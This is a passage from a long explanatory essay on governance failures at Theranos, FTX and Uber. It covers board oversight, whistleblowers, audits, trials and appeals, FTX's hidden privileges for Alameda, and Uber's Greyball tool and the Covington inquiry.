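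What the directors knew is harder to establish, because only a few have spoken under oath. Mattis testified at Holmes's trial that he had believed Theranos ran its tests on its own machines until he learned otherwise from press reports. He said he would have wanted to know, since a board can't help with problems it hears about only afterwards. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2017 on the depositions of other directors in an investor's lawsuit. Gary Roughead, a retired admiral, said he had not known about the commercial machines until the newspaper reported on them. Shultz said he had assumed that the company's own technology ran the tests, and that it had not occurred to him to probe. He also testified, according to Carreyrou, that the board never took votes because Holmes would do whatever she had decided.

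The directors had an obvious reason to say that nobody told them anything, but their testimony also reflects poorly on them because, by their own account, they didn't ask which machine was testing patients' blood. Debbie Wang, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, told the Los Angeles Times that she did not think any investor or director had "ever really dug into" the science. Shultz had less excuse than the other directors because his grandson told him in 2014 that something was wrong.

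### A warning from the laboratory

Tyler Shultz, George Shultz's grandson, joined Theranos in 2013 and became friends with Cheung. He did not testify at Holmes's trial, so the account of his complaints comes from his interviews and from Carreyrou, who obtained some of the emails.

In early 2014 Shultz took his doubts about the quality checks to Holmes, who sent him to a vice president, but the answers did not satisfy him. He then used a false name to ask New York State's health department about a laboratory that ran proficiency samples on different machines from its patients' samples. An official replied that this would break federal rules. Shultz wrote to Holmes again, this time in detail, and Balwani replied, belittling his understanding of statistics and laboratory science. Shultz resigned in April. Cheung took her concerns to Balwani and testified that he questioned whether she was qualified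 to raise them. She left at about the same time as Shultz.

Both of them then went to George Shultz's house and told him what they had seen. He did not believe them. Holmes had assured him that the technology worked, and he continued to support her. The complaint reached Shultz, a director, only because an employee was his grandson. Theranos had no internal audit team to test the claim and no procedure for bringing it to the full board. Inaccurate results are among the risks that directors of a blood-testing company most clearly have a duty to oversee.

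A year later Carreyrou began asking questions, and Theranos turned to Boies Schiller Flexner, the law firm of the litigator David Boies. Tyler Shultz went to his grandfather's house to discuss the matter and found two of the firm's lawyers waiting upstairs. They wanted him to sign a statement and name the reporter's other sources. He refused, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal fees. A man waited for Cheung outside her new workplace and gave her a letter from the firm that threatened to sue her. The letter was addressed to a place where she had been staying for only a short time, so she concluded that somebody had been following her.

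Boies's law firm had accepted Theranos shares as part of its fee, and he joined the board in the fall of 2015. A lawyer's duty is to the client, and companies can properly protect trade secrets. But the board needed to hear what employees knew, and one of its members was now the lawyer responsible for stopping them from talking.

In September 2015 Cheung wrote to CMS. Inspectors arrived within days, without notice, and returned in November. They concluded that failings in the laboratory presented "immediate jeopardy" to patients' health, the most serious kind of finding. They recorded quality failures both on the Edison, Theranos's own device, and on tests that the company ran on modified commercial machines. According to the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of the inspection report, 29% of the quality checks on the company's own machines in October 2014 fell outside the acceptable range,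 close to the one in four that Cheung described.

Consequences followed quickly once a regulator had inspected the right machines. In May 2016 the public learned that Theranos had retracted tens of thousands of test results from the previous two years. Walgreens ended the partnership in June. In July CMS barred Holmes from owning or running a medical laboratory for two years, and in October the company said it would close its laboratories and testing centers. On appeal, Holmes argued that jurors should not have heard about the retracted tests because the law protects companies that voluntarily correct a danger. Nguyen upheld the trial judge's finding that the correction was not voluntary.

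Theranos began testing patients at Walgreens about two years before the inspection. Rosendorff had warned Holmes before the launch, and Cheung and Shultz did so within months of it. The people inside the company who could have stopped the tests had themselves promised them to Walgreens and investors. At her trial, Holmes said she wished the company had listened to Cheung and treated her differently.

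### Why Walgreens and the investors did not check

The drug company Pfizer, a potential customer, worked briefly with Theranos in 2008 on a study of its technology. A Pfizer scientist asked technical questions, found the answers evasive, and had no meaningful dealings with Theranos after that year. Holmes later put the logos of Pfizer and two other drug companies on reports that praised the device, and told Walgreens that these were the companies' independent assessments. Witnesses from the companies testified that the companies had not validated the technology or allowed Theranos to use their logos.

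Walgreens could have discovered the forgery by calling Pfizer. It did hire a laboratory consultant, Kevin Hunter. According to *Bad Blood*, he asked in 2010 to see Theranos's laboratory and to compare its results with those of an ordinary one. Theranos refused both requests, citing secrecy, and Walgreens later excluded Hunter from its calls with the company. An executive told him that Walgreens could not risk rejecting Theranos and then having its rival CVS make a deal for a machine that worked. Experts at Johns Hopkins University reviewed Theranos's data for Walgreens and were impressed, but they never tested a machine.

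The executive's reasoning is easier to understand as a bet. If the device had been real, Walgreens would have lost a great deal by missing it, whereas a failed partnership would cost it a limited sum. VC firms accept a high rate of failure for the same reason. But a test of the machine would have cost very little compared with either loss. Theranos refused one, which denied Walgreens the one piece of evidence that would have settled whether the device worked, and Walgreens dropped the idea because it feared that Holmes would take the deal elsewhere.

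Investors had similar reasons to hold back from asking questions. Lisa Peterson, who handled an investment of about $100 million for the family of Betsy DeVos, testified that her team avoided asking too much because it might upset Holmes and cost them their invitation to invest. Several of the largest late investors were wealthy families and individuals, such as the Waltons and Rupert Murdoch, who had few specialists in medical testing. Each may also have been reassured by the other investors and by the famous people on the board.

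People who asked for a demonstration often saw a staged one. Staff took blood from a guest's finger and put the sample into a Theranos machine, which ran a "null protocol", a routine that tested nothing. Meanwhile, employees ran some of the samples on commercial machines out of sight. Multiple investors testified that Holmes and Balwani had led them to believe Theranos used only its own devices.

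Bill Maris, who ran the VC firm Google Ventures, told *Business Insider* in 2015 that his firm had considered investing in Theranos and sent an employee to a Walgreens for a blood test. The employee found that Theranos wanted to draw blood from a vein in the ordinary way, and the firm did not invest. Theranos drew blood from veins so often that Walgreens reduced the number of stores offering the service, although Holmes and Balwani were telling investors that the partnership was growing.

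The company's finances differed just as sharply from what investors heard.

| | What Holmes and Balwani told investors | What the records showed |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2014 | more than $100 million | a little more than $100,000 |
| Results for 2015 | a projected profit of $230 million | total income of about $1.9 million, before any costs |
| Past revenue from the Defense Department | $200 million | no revenue from any source in 2012 or 2013 |

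The first row comes from the SEC and the other two from the testimony that Nguyen summarized. The company's 2014 revenue was roughly a thousandth of what Holmes had promised. Startups often miss their forecasts, and wild optimism isn't a crime, but the claim about the Defense Department described money that Theranos had supposedly already earned. Holmes and Balwani also led investors to believe that the military was using the device on the battlefield. Mattis testified that the military never did. The department had only explored the idea, and used the technology in a study of burn patients.

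Theranos could choose among eager investors, and some accepted projections instead of audited accounts, which would have shown the missing revenue immediately.

### What the juries decided

Prosecutors charged Holmes and Balwani each with two counts of conspiracy, one against investors and one against patients, and ten counts of wire fraud, the use of electronic communications to carry out a fraud. The judge separated the trials because Holmes said that Balwani had abused her, which he denied. Her trial ran from 2021 to January 2022, and his followed later that year.

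| Count | Charge | Holmes | Balwani |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conspiracy against investors | guilty | guilty |
| 2 | Conspiracy against patients | not guilty | guilty |
| 3 | Fraud on Alan Eisenman, investor, 2013 | no verdict | guilty |
| 4 | Fraud on Chris Lucas, investor, 2013 | no verdict | guilty |
| 5 | Fraud on John Bryan Tolbert, investor, 2013 | no verdict | guilty |
| 6 | Fraud on Brian Grossman, investor, 2014 | guilty | guilty |
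| 7 | Fraud on Lisa Peterson, investor, 2014 | guilty | guilty |
| 8 | Fraud on Daniel Mosley, investor, 2014 | guilty | guilty |
| 9 | Fraud on a patient | dismissed during trial | guilty |
| 10–12 | Fraud on patients (three counts) | not guilty | guilty |

To convict Holmes of defrauding patients, the jury had to be sure that she intended to cheat them out of their money. Her acquittals on those counts therefore do not show that the tests were sound or that patients came to no harm. She had spoken to the investors herself but had not dealt with the patients, and one juror later told reporters that the jury had seen her as a step removed from them. Balwani ran the laboratory, and prosecutors linked him to the delivery of wrong results and the purchase of advertisements in Arizona, so his jury may have found it easier to connect him to the patients. The two were also tried separately, before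 different juries.

The verdicts provide even less evidence about the board. The jury in a fraud trial decides whether the defendant meant to deceive, and a victim's carelessness is no defense, so neither jury had to consider whether Walgreens, the investors or the directors should have known better. Lawyers on both sides had reason to ask Mattis what Holmes had told him, but little reason to ask what a more expert board would have done.

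A director who understood laboratories and could see the quality records would very probably have found the problem. A Pfizer scientist became suspicious after asking some technical questions, Google Ventures after a single visit to a pharmacy, and Cheung after a few months in her first job. It is much less certain that such a director could have stopped the tests. Holmes had the votes to remove anyone who objected, and in 2008 she had won over a board that had the power to dismiss her. An expert director could still have resigned publicly or gone to CMS, as Cheung in effect did with far less authority.

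### Sentences, and what happened to the directors

The trial judge sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison and Balwani to 155. He also ordered them to repay $452 million: $397 million to twelve investors and the rest to Walgreens and another partner, the grocery chain Safeway. Both began their sentences in the spring of 2023.

In February 2025, Nguyen and two other judges upheld the convictions, sentences and repayment order. Both defendants asked the court to reconsider, and it refused Holmes in May and Balwani in December. The *Appendix* (2026) to Balwani's Supreme Court petition reproduces the order denying his request. The Supreme Court has since refused to hear his case, as Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge* reports, leaving his sentence of nearly 13 years in place.

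A judge reduced Holmes's sentence to 123 months in 2026 under a retroactive change to the federal sentencing guidelines, according to The News International's *Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes approved for halfway house move next year* (2026). She is due to move to a halfway house in Texas in August 2027. She has also asked President Trump to release her early, and the Justice Department listed the request as pending in January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Elizabeth Holmes Asks Trump for Early Prison Release After Fraud* (2026) notes that she will still owe restitution even if he agrees.

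The outside directors faced no comparable consequences. Prosecutors charged only Holmes and Balwani, and the SEC charged only them and the company. No court has held an outside director liable. Shareholders would have struggled to prove the bad faith that an oversight claim requires. Investors who sued mostly pursued the company and its two leaders. Many others gave up their right to sue in 2017 in exchange for extra shares, which became worthless when Theranos closed in 2018. The statesmen and generals had left the board by March 2018. Mattis, who lost the $85,000 of his own money he had invested in the company, was secretary of defense by then.

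## FTX: what the bankruptcy reports show

Early on November 11, 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried agreed to resign as chief executive of FTX. His replacement, John J. Ray III, put the company into bankruptcy the same day. Ray was a restructuring specialist who had worked on what was left of Enron, the energy trader that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Within a week, he told the court in *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions* (Ray, 2022) that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls".

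Much more is known about FTX's internal workings than about Theranos's boardroom, because FTX's new managers took over its emails, bank statements and computer code. In addition, four of Bankman-Fried's close colleagues pleaded guilty, and three of them testified against him.

### How customers' money reached Alameda

FTX's customers expected to be able to withdraw their dollars and cryptocurrency at any time. Bankman-Fried founded a trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2017, two years before FTX opened. He owned 90% of Alameda, and Gary Wang, his former college roommate and FTX's chief technology officer, owned the rest. Alameda was FTX's largest customer and its main market maker. A market maker constantly offers to buy and sell so that other traders can find someone to trade with. Exchanges need market makers, but Bankman-Fried controlled both companies and could let one favor the other.

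The simplest way for customers' money to reach Alameda was through bank deposits. Wang testified that when customers thought they were depositing money into FTX, some of it "went into Alameda's bank account instead", according to the federal appeals ruling in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (Parker, 2026). Some went to an account belonging to an Alameda subsidiary called North Dimension. FTX credited customers with the deposits, so they still saw the right balance on their screens, but Alameda had the cash and could spend it.

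The second route was through the exchange's software. An ordinary customer can't withdraw more than the account and its collateral allow. Wang told the jury that he and Bankman-Fried had written "special privileges" for Alameda into the code, which let its balance go negative and gave it a $65 billion line of credit. Market makers commonly get some credit, but Alameda's limit was more than four times the total assets on FTX's main exchange, which Bankman-Fried put at around $15 billion at the end of 2021. Prosecutors showed that the permission to go negative dated from July 31, 2019, the same day Bankman-Fried wrote on Twitter that Alameda's account was "just like everyone else's".

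Alameda also had a secret exemption from parts of FTX's automatic liquidation system, which sells a borrower's holdings before they become worth less than the debt. For example, a trader might put up $100, borrow $400 of other customers' money through the exchange, and buy $500 of bitcoin. The exchange's software would sell the bitcoin if its price fell by 15%, when it would be worth $425 and still cover the loan.

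| | Ordinary trader | Exempt trader |
|---|---|---|
| The bitcoin falls 15%, to $425 | The exchange sells it, recovers the $400 and leaves the trader $25 | The trader keeps the bitcoin and the debt |
| The bitcoin falls 50%, to $250 | The trader has already sold and owes nothing | The trader has $250 of bitcoin and owes $400 |
| Possible loss to other customers | none | $150 |

If the exempt trader may also run a negative balance, it can withdraw another $200 that it doesn't have, and the possible loss grows to $350. Even with ordinary traders, the price may drop too fast in a sudden crash for the software to sell in time. Bankman-Fried testified that he had wanted to stop the software from liquidating Alameda by mistake, which could have disrupted the whole exchange. A short delay and a check by a person would have addressed that reasonable worry without secrecy or a $65 billion credit line.

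The arrangement became dangerous when cryptocurrency prices fell. Alameda's net assets dropped from more than $40 billion in late 2021 to about $10 billion in June 2022, and its lenders began to recall their loans. Caroline Ellison, then running Alameda, testified that Bankman-Fried told her to repay them with FTX customers' money and to send one lender a false balance sheet. Customers' money also paid for investments, real estate and political donations. By the time Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, learned that Alameda was borrowing from customers, it had borrowed $13 billion. On November 2 a news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet, which set off the rush of withdrawals.

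### The missing controls

Bankman-Fried owned enough of FTX to control it without special voting shares like those Holmes had. According to Ray, he held about 75% of FTX Trading, the company behind the main exchange, and about 53% of the company behind a smaller exchange for Americans. Roughly 600 outside investors shared the remaining quarter of FTX Trading, and none that Ray knew of had more than 2% of any part of the group. Investors with stakes that small have little reason to pay for monitoring. As Ray understood it, many of the companies in the FTX group never held a board meeting, whereas Theranos's directors did meet.

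John Ray, who became FTX's chief executive when it filed for bankruptcy, could not find an accurate list of the group's bank accounts or of the people authorized to sign for them. His team could not compile a complete list of employees or locate some people who seemed to work there. The group had no accounting department and paid outsiders to do the work. Employees requested payments in an online chat, where various supervisors approved them by replying with emojis. Company money bought homes in the Bahamas for staff and advisers, some of whom appeared in the property records as the owners. Alameda's books recorded loans of $1 billion to Bankman-Fried and $543 million to Singh.

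When a company approves payments by emoji, nobody can later establish who approved what, on what information, or whether that person had the authority. Bankman-Fried made approvals harder to trace by using messaging apps that deleted messages after a short time and encouraging employees to do the same. Many small companies approve payments by emoji, and those payments aren't necessarily bad, but FTX was handling $10 billion to $15 billion of trades a day by 2022.

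FTX also protected its cryptocurrency poorly. Anyone who has the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet, in effect a long password, can move what is in it. FTX used an unsecured group email account to access its private keys, and did not check its records daily against the blockchain, the public ledger of cryptocurrency transactions. On the day of the bankruptcy filing, somebody moved at least $372 million out of FTX's wallets without authorization.

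Ray published more detail in April 2023 in his *First Interim Report to the Independent Directors on Control Failures at the FTX Exchanges*. Fifty-six companies in the group had produced no financial statements. Thirty-five kept their books in QuickBooks, a program designed for small businesses, and bookkeepers had left about 80,000 transactions in a catch-all category called "Ask My Accountant". The group had no dedicated financial risk, audit or treasury department. Bankman-Fried had described Alameda as "unauditable" in an internal message, adding, "We sometimes find $50m of assets lying around that we lost track of."

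Some subsidiaries were in much better condition. LedgerX, the group's derivatives exchange, held licenses from the federal Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Bankman-Fried and Wang did not control its digital assets, and Ray judged it solvent on the information he had. LedgerX held $303 million of the roughly $564 million in cash that his team had traced across the group by November 17. The comparison shows that Bankman-Fried could own a company without being able to use its customers' money, provided that other people controlled the accounts. It doesn't prove that regulation made the difference, because FTX bought LedgerX with its licenses and staff already in place.

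FTX's problems went beyond its lack of a risk management team or chief risk officer, which Bankman-Fried testified was by far his biggest mistake. That admission also suits his defense, since an oversight isn't a crime. A risk officer who could see Alameda's account would have noticed that it was billions of dollars below zero. But the officer would have reported this to Bankman-Fried, who had arranged for the account to be able to go negative, and there was no working board to take it to next.

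Ray, like other new managers, had an interest in blaming his predecessors, and his team was preparing claims against former insiders. He wrote the declaration after only six days and warned that he had no confidence in the balance sheets he included. His descriptions of the missing records are more reliable than his general judgments, because Bankman-Fried could have refuted them by producing a list of bank accounts or the minutes of a board meeting. Wang's testimony agrees with Ray's account of the central point, Alameda's privileges, although Wang had a reason to please prosecutors, who could recommend a lighter sentence.

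### What happened to people who objected

Ray believed that many employees, including some senior executives, did not know that customers' money was missing. Some learned of it only days before the bankruptcy, at a secretly recorded meeting. Christian Drappi, an Alameda engineer, testified that Ellison told staff at the meeting that Alameda had repaid its loans with FTX customers' money. When asked who had decided to do this, she named Sam Bankman-Fried.

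Ray's April 2023 report describes two employees who had raised concerns before the bankruptcy. The president of FTX's American exchange argued with Bankman-Fried and Singh about the lack of delegated authority, a formal management structure and key staff. His bonus shrank drastically, and a senior company lawyer told him to apologize to Bankman-Fried. He refused and later resigned. The second employee, a lawyer, had learned that Alameda was using a North Dimension account to send money to FTX customers, and had complained about Alameda's weak controls and risk management. The group dismissed her less than three months after hiring her.

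The bankruptcy court later appointed an outside examiner, who investigated these complaints. *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (Cleary, 2024) states that the group paid more than $25 million in settlements with whistleblowers. A settlement doesn't prove that a complaint was correct, since companies also pay to settle weak claims, and the total doesn't show how many complaints concerned customers' deposits rather than licensing, pay or other matters. But the payments mean that senior people at FTX knew of serious complaints and had the money to respond to them. At a company with an audit committee, settlements of this size would normally come before independent directors, who could ask what the complaints were about.

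Complaints at FTX went to company lawyers, and Cleary examined three of those lawyers: Daniel Friedberg, Can Sun and Ryne Miller. Friedberg had worked for both FTX and Alameda, which put him on both sides of any dealing between the exchange and its largest borrower. In a 2023 lawsuit against him, Ray's team alleged, among other things, that he had helped to pay off whistleblowers.

Sun, FTX's general counsel, testified at the trial that as the company was collapsing, Bankman-Fried asked him to think of legal justifications for the missing money. According to Parker, Sun replied that the facts did not support the theoretical ones he could come up with, and Bankman-Fried was "not surprised at all".

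Singh had complained to Bankman-Fried more than once about excessive spending on real estate and celebrity endorsements. When he understood where the money came from, he wanted to resign, because he "knew" he was becoming party to "something heinously criminal". He didn't go to a regulator. He had signed blank checks that hid the source of political donations, and had backdated and falsified revenue figures on Bankman-Fried's instructions. Most of the people best placed to report the fraud had taken part in it, whereas Cheung and Shultz at Theranos had little to lose legally by speaking.

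### What the outside lawyers and auditors saw

Cleary's appointment resulted from a dispute about the independence of Ray's investigators, who came largely from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The firm had worked for FTX before the bankruptcy and had represented Bankman-Fried when he bought shares in Robinhood, a stock-trading company. The bankruptcy judge approved the firm's role and refused to appoint an examiner, but a federal appeals court ruled in January 2024 that the law required one in a case this large if the government's bankruptcy watchdog requested one.

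The appeals court wanted an outsider to investigate, but Cleary had only about two months and relied heavily on work that lawyers for Ray's team had already done. This saved the creditors a great deal of money, but it made his first report partly a review of other investigations, so where Cleary and Ray agree, their findings aren't independent. This reliance matters most where Sullivan & Cromwell's own conduct was in question. Cleary devoted a long chapter to whether the firm had adequately disclosed its conflicts of interest, and recommended further investigation. In a second report, in September 2024, he found no evidence that the firm had known about the fraud.

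Bankman-Fried complains that the firm became an arm of the prosecution. He cites more than 150 requests it handled for prosecutors and its analyses of hundreds of thousands of documents. Parker agreed with the trial judge that this was extensive cooperation but not a joint investigation. The firm had no role before the grand jury, did not take part directly in the prosecutors' witness interviews and had no meaningful part in their strategy. FTX's new managers also gave Bankman-Fried about a million documents.

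FTX had plenty of outside professional advice. Cleary's first report has 21 entries on law firms and lawyers, and others on accountants, valuation firms, consultants, lobbyists and banks. He withheld the names of eight of the law firms. A firm's inclusion in the report is not a finding of wrongdoing, and many of these firms did narrow work.

Testimony about FTX's lawyers explains how the company could have so many advisers without any of them stopping the misuse of customers' money. Bankman-Fried wanted to tell the jury that lawyers had set up North Dimension, written the payment agreement between FTX and Alameda, structured the loans to executives and drafted the terms of service. At a hearing without the jury, he could not recall discussing with them whether Alameda could spend customers' deposits, and he admitted that he had not told them the loans came from customers' money. A lawyer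 who sees only the loan agreement may find nothing wrong with it. The criminal case did not have to decide whether the lawyers should have asked where a startup's founders were getting a billion dollars.

Armanino issued an audit opinion on the American business's 2021 accounts, and Prager Metis issued one on the main exchange's. Ray told the court not to rely on either set of accounts. He could find no audited accounts for Alameda or for the companies that held the group's venture investments.

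This gap made the opinions almost useless to customers. Suppose an exchange owes its customers $10 billion, holds $2 billion and has lent $8 billion to a sister company. On paper it can pay everyone, but whether it actually can depends on what the sister company owns, and an auditor who hasn't examined that company can't know. Two audit firms examined separate businesses and nobody examined Alameda, so losses could be hidden there. Wang testified that this happened in 2021, when a customer exploited a flaw in FTX's margin system and left it with a loss of hundreds of millions of dollars. Bankman-Fried had Alameda absorb the loss because investors saw FTX's accounts but not Alameda's.

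The opinions covered accounts for the year ending December 31, 2021, when Alameda was still worth tens of billions of dollars on paper, so even an excellent audit could not have found the money Alameda took in the summer of 2022. A good auditor would still have asked hard questions about an exchange whose biggest borrower had the same owner. In 2024, the SEC accused Prager Metis of failing to understand the risk in this relationship and of wrongly stating that its work met professional standards. The firm paid to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

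An ordinary audit of a private company does not certify its controls. Auditors test whether the accounts are fairly stated, often using documents that managers supply, and they may design extra tests if the controls look poor. FTX's later accounts show that its figures could be misleading. A balance sheet for the main exchange and its subsidiaries, dated September 30, 2022, listed assets of about $2.26 billion and liabilities of only $466 million, but the liabilities left out the cryptocurrency that the exchange owed its customers.

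### The convictions and the appeal

A jury found Bankman-Fried guilty on all seven counts in November 2023, after a trial of about four weeks. Two counts were for wire fraud against customers and Alameda's lenders, and the other five were for conspiracy to commit fraud or launder money. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11.02 billion. Ellison later received two years, while Wang and Singh avoided prison. Ryan Salame, an FTX executive who did not testify, received seven and a half years for campaign finance and money-transmission offenses.

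Kaplan put customers' losses at about $8 billion, investors' at $1.7 billion and lenders' at $1.3 billion, as Neumeister (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*. He also found that Bankman-Fried repeatedly lied on the witness stand, which is a reason to be careful with his account of what he knew and when.

Parker and two other appeals judges upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction on June 12, 2026. They also upheld the forfeiture, which they did not consider an unconstitutionally excessive fine (American Bankruptcy Institute, *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*, 2026). In September, Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to hear the case and decide whether evidence of victims' losses belongs in this kind of fraud trial and whether the forfeiture is constitutional (Law360, *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*). The government's response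 was due on November 16 (EconoTimes, *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts*, 2026).

He has also applied to President Trump for a pardon. The Justice Department's website listed the request in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried seeking Trump pardon* (2026). It may not help him soon, because the category he chose takes effect only after the applicant has served the sentence, as Hoffman (2026) points out in *Bankman-Fried Petitions for Pardon To Overturn ‘Captain Ahab’ Judge*.

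### Was FTX solvent?

Bankman-Fried still maintains that FTX was solvent and merely ran out of cash. Molly White, who writes a newsletter about the cryptocurrency industry, quotes his definition of solvency as "more assets than liabilities". His argument has become more persuasive to outsiders since the bankruptcy plan promised most customers more than 100% of their claims, because full repayment may suggest that the money was never really gone.

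This argument has some merit, since a company can own valuable things that it can't sell in a week, and a bank with sound loans can fail in a panic. The criminal trial didn't settle the matter either. Kaplan stopped the defense from presenting evidence of what FTX's investments were later worth, while prosecutors told the jury that victims had permanently lost their money. Parker assumed for the sake of argument that Kaplan had let prosecutors go too far, but held that the other evidence was too strong for the error to have changed the verdict.

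Solvency is not a defense to fraud. The Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that a person who uses an important lie to obtain someone's money commits fraud even without meaning to leave the victim poorer. Bank depositors know that the bank lends out their money, and regulators limit how it does so, but FTX's customers had not agreed to lend to Alameda. FTX's terms of service said that customers still owned the cryptocurrency in their accounts, and Bankman-Fried publicly assured them that it was safe. The relevant test for a company that has made this promise is whether it holds its customers' assets, and FTX did not hold them.

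Bankman-Fried's evidence is weak even by his own definition. He testified that when he wrote "FTX is fine. Assets are fine" that November, Alameda's assets exceeded its debts, including the $8 billion it owed FTX, by about $10 billion. Shortly afterwards the surplus had fallen to "only a little bit above" zero, and he deleted the message.

The surplus could vanish so quickly because Alameda held large amounts of cryptocurrency tied to FTX itself, including FTT, a token FTX had created. Suppose a company creates 100 tokens, sells one for $10 and keeps the other 99. It can record $990 of assets, but nobody has offered to buy 99 tokens at that price. Potential buyers will also lose interest if the company gets into trouble, so assets like these are worth least when an exchange needs them to pay its customers.

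The solvency of the smaller American exchange is less clear. Bankman-Fried has said it could pay its customers in full, Sullivan & Cromwell reported a shortfall, and Cleary recommended further investigation.

The repayment plan that the bankruptcy court approved in October 2024 valued each customer's cryptocurrency at its price when FTX filed for bankruptcy, near the bottom of the market. This put one bitcoin at about $16,900. Customers with smaller claims were to receive roughly 118% of that value, or about $20,000 per bitcoin, which was enough to buy only about a third of one at the time, when the price was above $60,000. Customers who had left dollars at FTX got them back with interest after a long wait. FTX's preferred shareholders, who had invested about $1.7 billion, were to share at most $230 million.

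The money for these payments came partly from recovered cash and cryptocurrency, some of which had risen sharply in price, and partly from selling investments. One of the best investments was in Anthropic, the AI developer that makes Claude. The group had paid $500 million for its shares, and Ray's team sold them in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, roughly a sixth of the customers' losses by Kaplan's count. White describes the investment as a substantial help in repaying customers. Anthropic's value has multiplied since then, so Bankman-Fried can also argue that the creditors would be even richer if Ray had waited to sell.

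The later rise in the price of Anthropic shares is not evidence that FTX's controls worked, even if Bankman-Fried was right about the company. The group's managers chose the investment without the customers' permission, in companies whose assets could not be determined from their books, and nobody had the power to stop them if they chose badly. If AI companies had lost value in 2023, the same decision would have made the shortfall larger. Controls should be judged by what people could have known and prevented when the money moved.

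The customers also bore a risk without compensation. Someone who knowingly buys shares in a young AI company may lose everything but profits if it succeeds. FTX's customers could lose their deposits if Alameda's bets failed. If the bets succeeded, Bankman-Fried and Wang, who owned Alameda, would have kept the profit, and the customers would at best have gotten their deposits back.

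## Uber: what the inquiries, the crash investigation and the lawsuits show

Unlike Theranos, Uber had a product that worked, and its early investors did extremely well. The VC firm Benchmark invested $12 million, and by August 2017 its stake was worth more than $7 billion, according to a filing by Kalanick's lawyers quoted in Fortune (2017). The people Uber harmed mostly had no share in those gains. They included employees whose harassment complaints led to no action, passengers and drivers whose personal data hackers stole, and a woman killed by one of its test cars.

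A law firm examined Uber's workplace, prosecutors examined the concealment of a data breach, and crash investigators examined the self-driving unit, but no inquiry covered the whole company.

### Greyball

Uber practiced regulatory entrepreneurship openly, by starting service in cities without permission and asking its customers to support it. In March 2017 the *New York Times* reported that Uber had also secretly used a tool called Greyball to avoid officials who were trying to catch its drivers. Staff looked for accounts that opened the app near government offices or used credit cards linked to police credit unions. Once staff tagged an official, the app showed that person cars that didn't exist. In 2014, when Uber was operating in Portland, Oregon, without approval, inspectors there tried to order rides and could not get any.

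Uber replied that it used the tool against people who broke its terms of service, including people who wanted to attack its drivers. Protecting drivers was a reasonable use, since taxi drivers in some cities had attacked them. But tricking inspectors is very different from lobbying, because inspectors who can't find the cars don't know how often drivers are breaking the city's rules. A city council that receives 20,000 emails from Uber's customers can still decide to enforce its rules.

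According to the *Times*, Uber's lawyers had approved the program and at least 50 people there knew about it. Within days of the article, Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, announced that the company would stop using Greyball against regulators. By June, Uber was facing a criminal investigation over the tool, according to Fortune's *Uber Board Adopts All Recommendations From Eric Holder Investigation* (2017). No trial followed, so the public account still depends largely on journalism.

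### The Covington inquiry

On February 19, 2017, Susan Fowler, a former Uber engineer, published a blog post about her year at the company. She wrote that her manager had propositioned her over company chat, and that human resources declined to punish him because he was a "high performer" and this was his first offense. She later met other women who said they had reported the same man.

The next day Uber hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, and Tammy Albarrán, both partners at the law firm Covington & Burling. Their team interviewed more than 200 current and former employees, ran anonymous online focus groups, and searched databases of over 3 million documents. A special committee of the board supervised the work. Two early investors, Mitch and Freada Kapor, objected that Holder had already worked for Uber. He had written to officials on the company's behalf about background checks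 for drivers.

The inquiry was large but covered only workplace issues. The committee asked about the problems Fowler described, whether Uber's policies could prevent and deal with harassment, discrimination and retaliation, and how the company could act on its commitment to diversity. It did not ask about Greyball, data security or the testing of self-driving cars.

The board adopted every recommendation unanimously on June 11. Uber published the 13 pages of recommendations but not the findings behind them, so outsiders have to guess what the lawyers found. Covington & Burling advised Uber to require receipts for expenses from staff at every level, to track complaints so that managers could spot repeat offenders, and to stop treating high performers differently. The last two match Fowler's account. Each recommendation suggests a problem, but law firms also recommend ordinary good practice,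 so the recommendations are only weak evidence of how often people had misbehaved. A second firm, Perkins Coie, looked into 215 complaints, and Uber said that June that it had fired more than 20 people.

The first recommendation was that the board consider giving some of Kalanick's responsibilities to other executives, in particular to a new chief operating officer who would be his "full partner". The lawyers also recommended more independent directors with experience on other boards, and said the board should consider an independent chair.

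Covington & Burling's most useful proposal for controlling risk was to make the audit committee larger and more independent, and to give Uber's compliance staff, an ombudsman or the internal auditor a direct line to it. They could then report serious problems "without having to go through management or the CEO". The three lines model gives internal audit this same route, but employees at Theranos had no such route. However, the lawyers said only that the committee "could" play this role, so the board could adopt the recommendation without committing to much.

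The lawyers also told Uber to rewrite its 14 official values and drop those that were redundant or that people had used "to justify poor behavior". They named "Let Builders Build", "Always Be Hustlin'", "Meritocracy and Toe-Stepping" and "Principled Confrontation". They did not say which of these were merely redundant, but some could easily be abused. Toe-stepping can encourage a junior engineer to contradict a vice president, which is healthy, but the vice president can also cite it to excuse bullying the engineer. A manager who believes in letting builders build may see anyone who reviews the builders' work as an obstacle.

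### How Kalanick gained board seats and lost his job

Kalanick's hold on the board came from contracts. In 2017 he had about 16% of the shareholders' votes and Benchmark had about 20%, according to the *Verified Complaint* (2017) that Benchmark filed when it sued him in Delaware that August. Kalanick and the main investors had agreed how they would all vote in elections for directors, and they changed the agreement in June 2016.

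| Who chose the director | Seats before June 2016 | Seats afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 1 | 1 |
| TPG, another investment firm | 1 | 1 |
| The firm of Uber's co-founder Garrett Camp | 1 | 1 |
| Reserved for the chief executive | 1 | 1 |
| Holders of most of the Class B common stock | 4 | 4 |
| Kalanick personally | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **8** | **11** |

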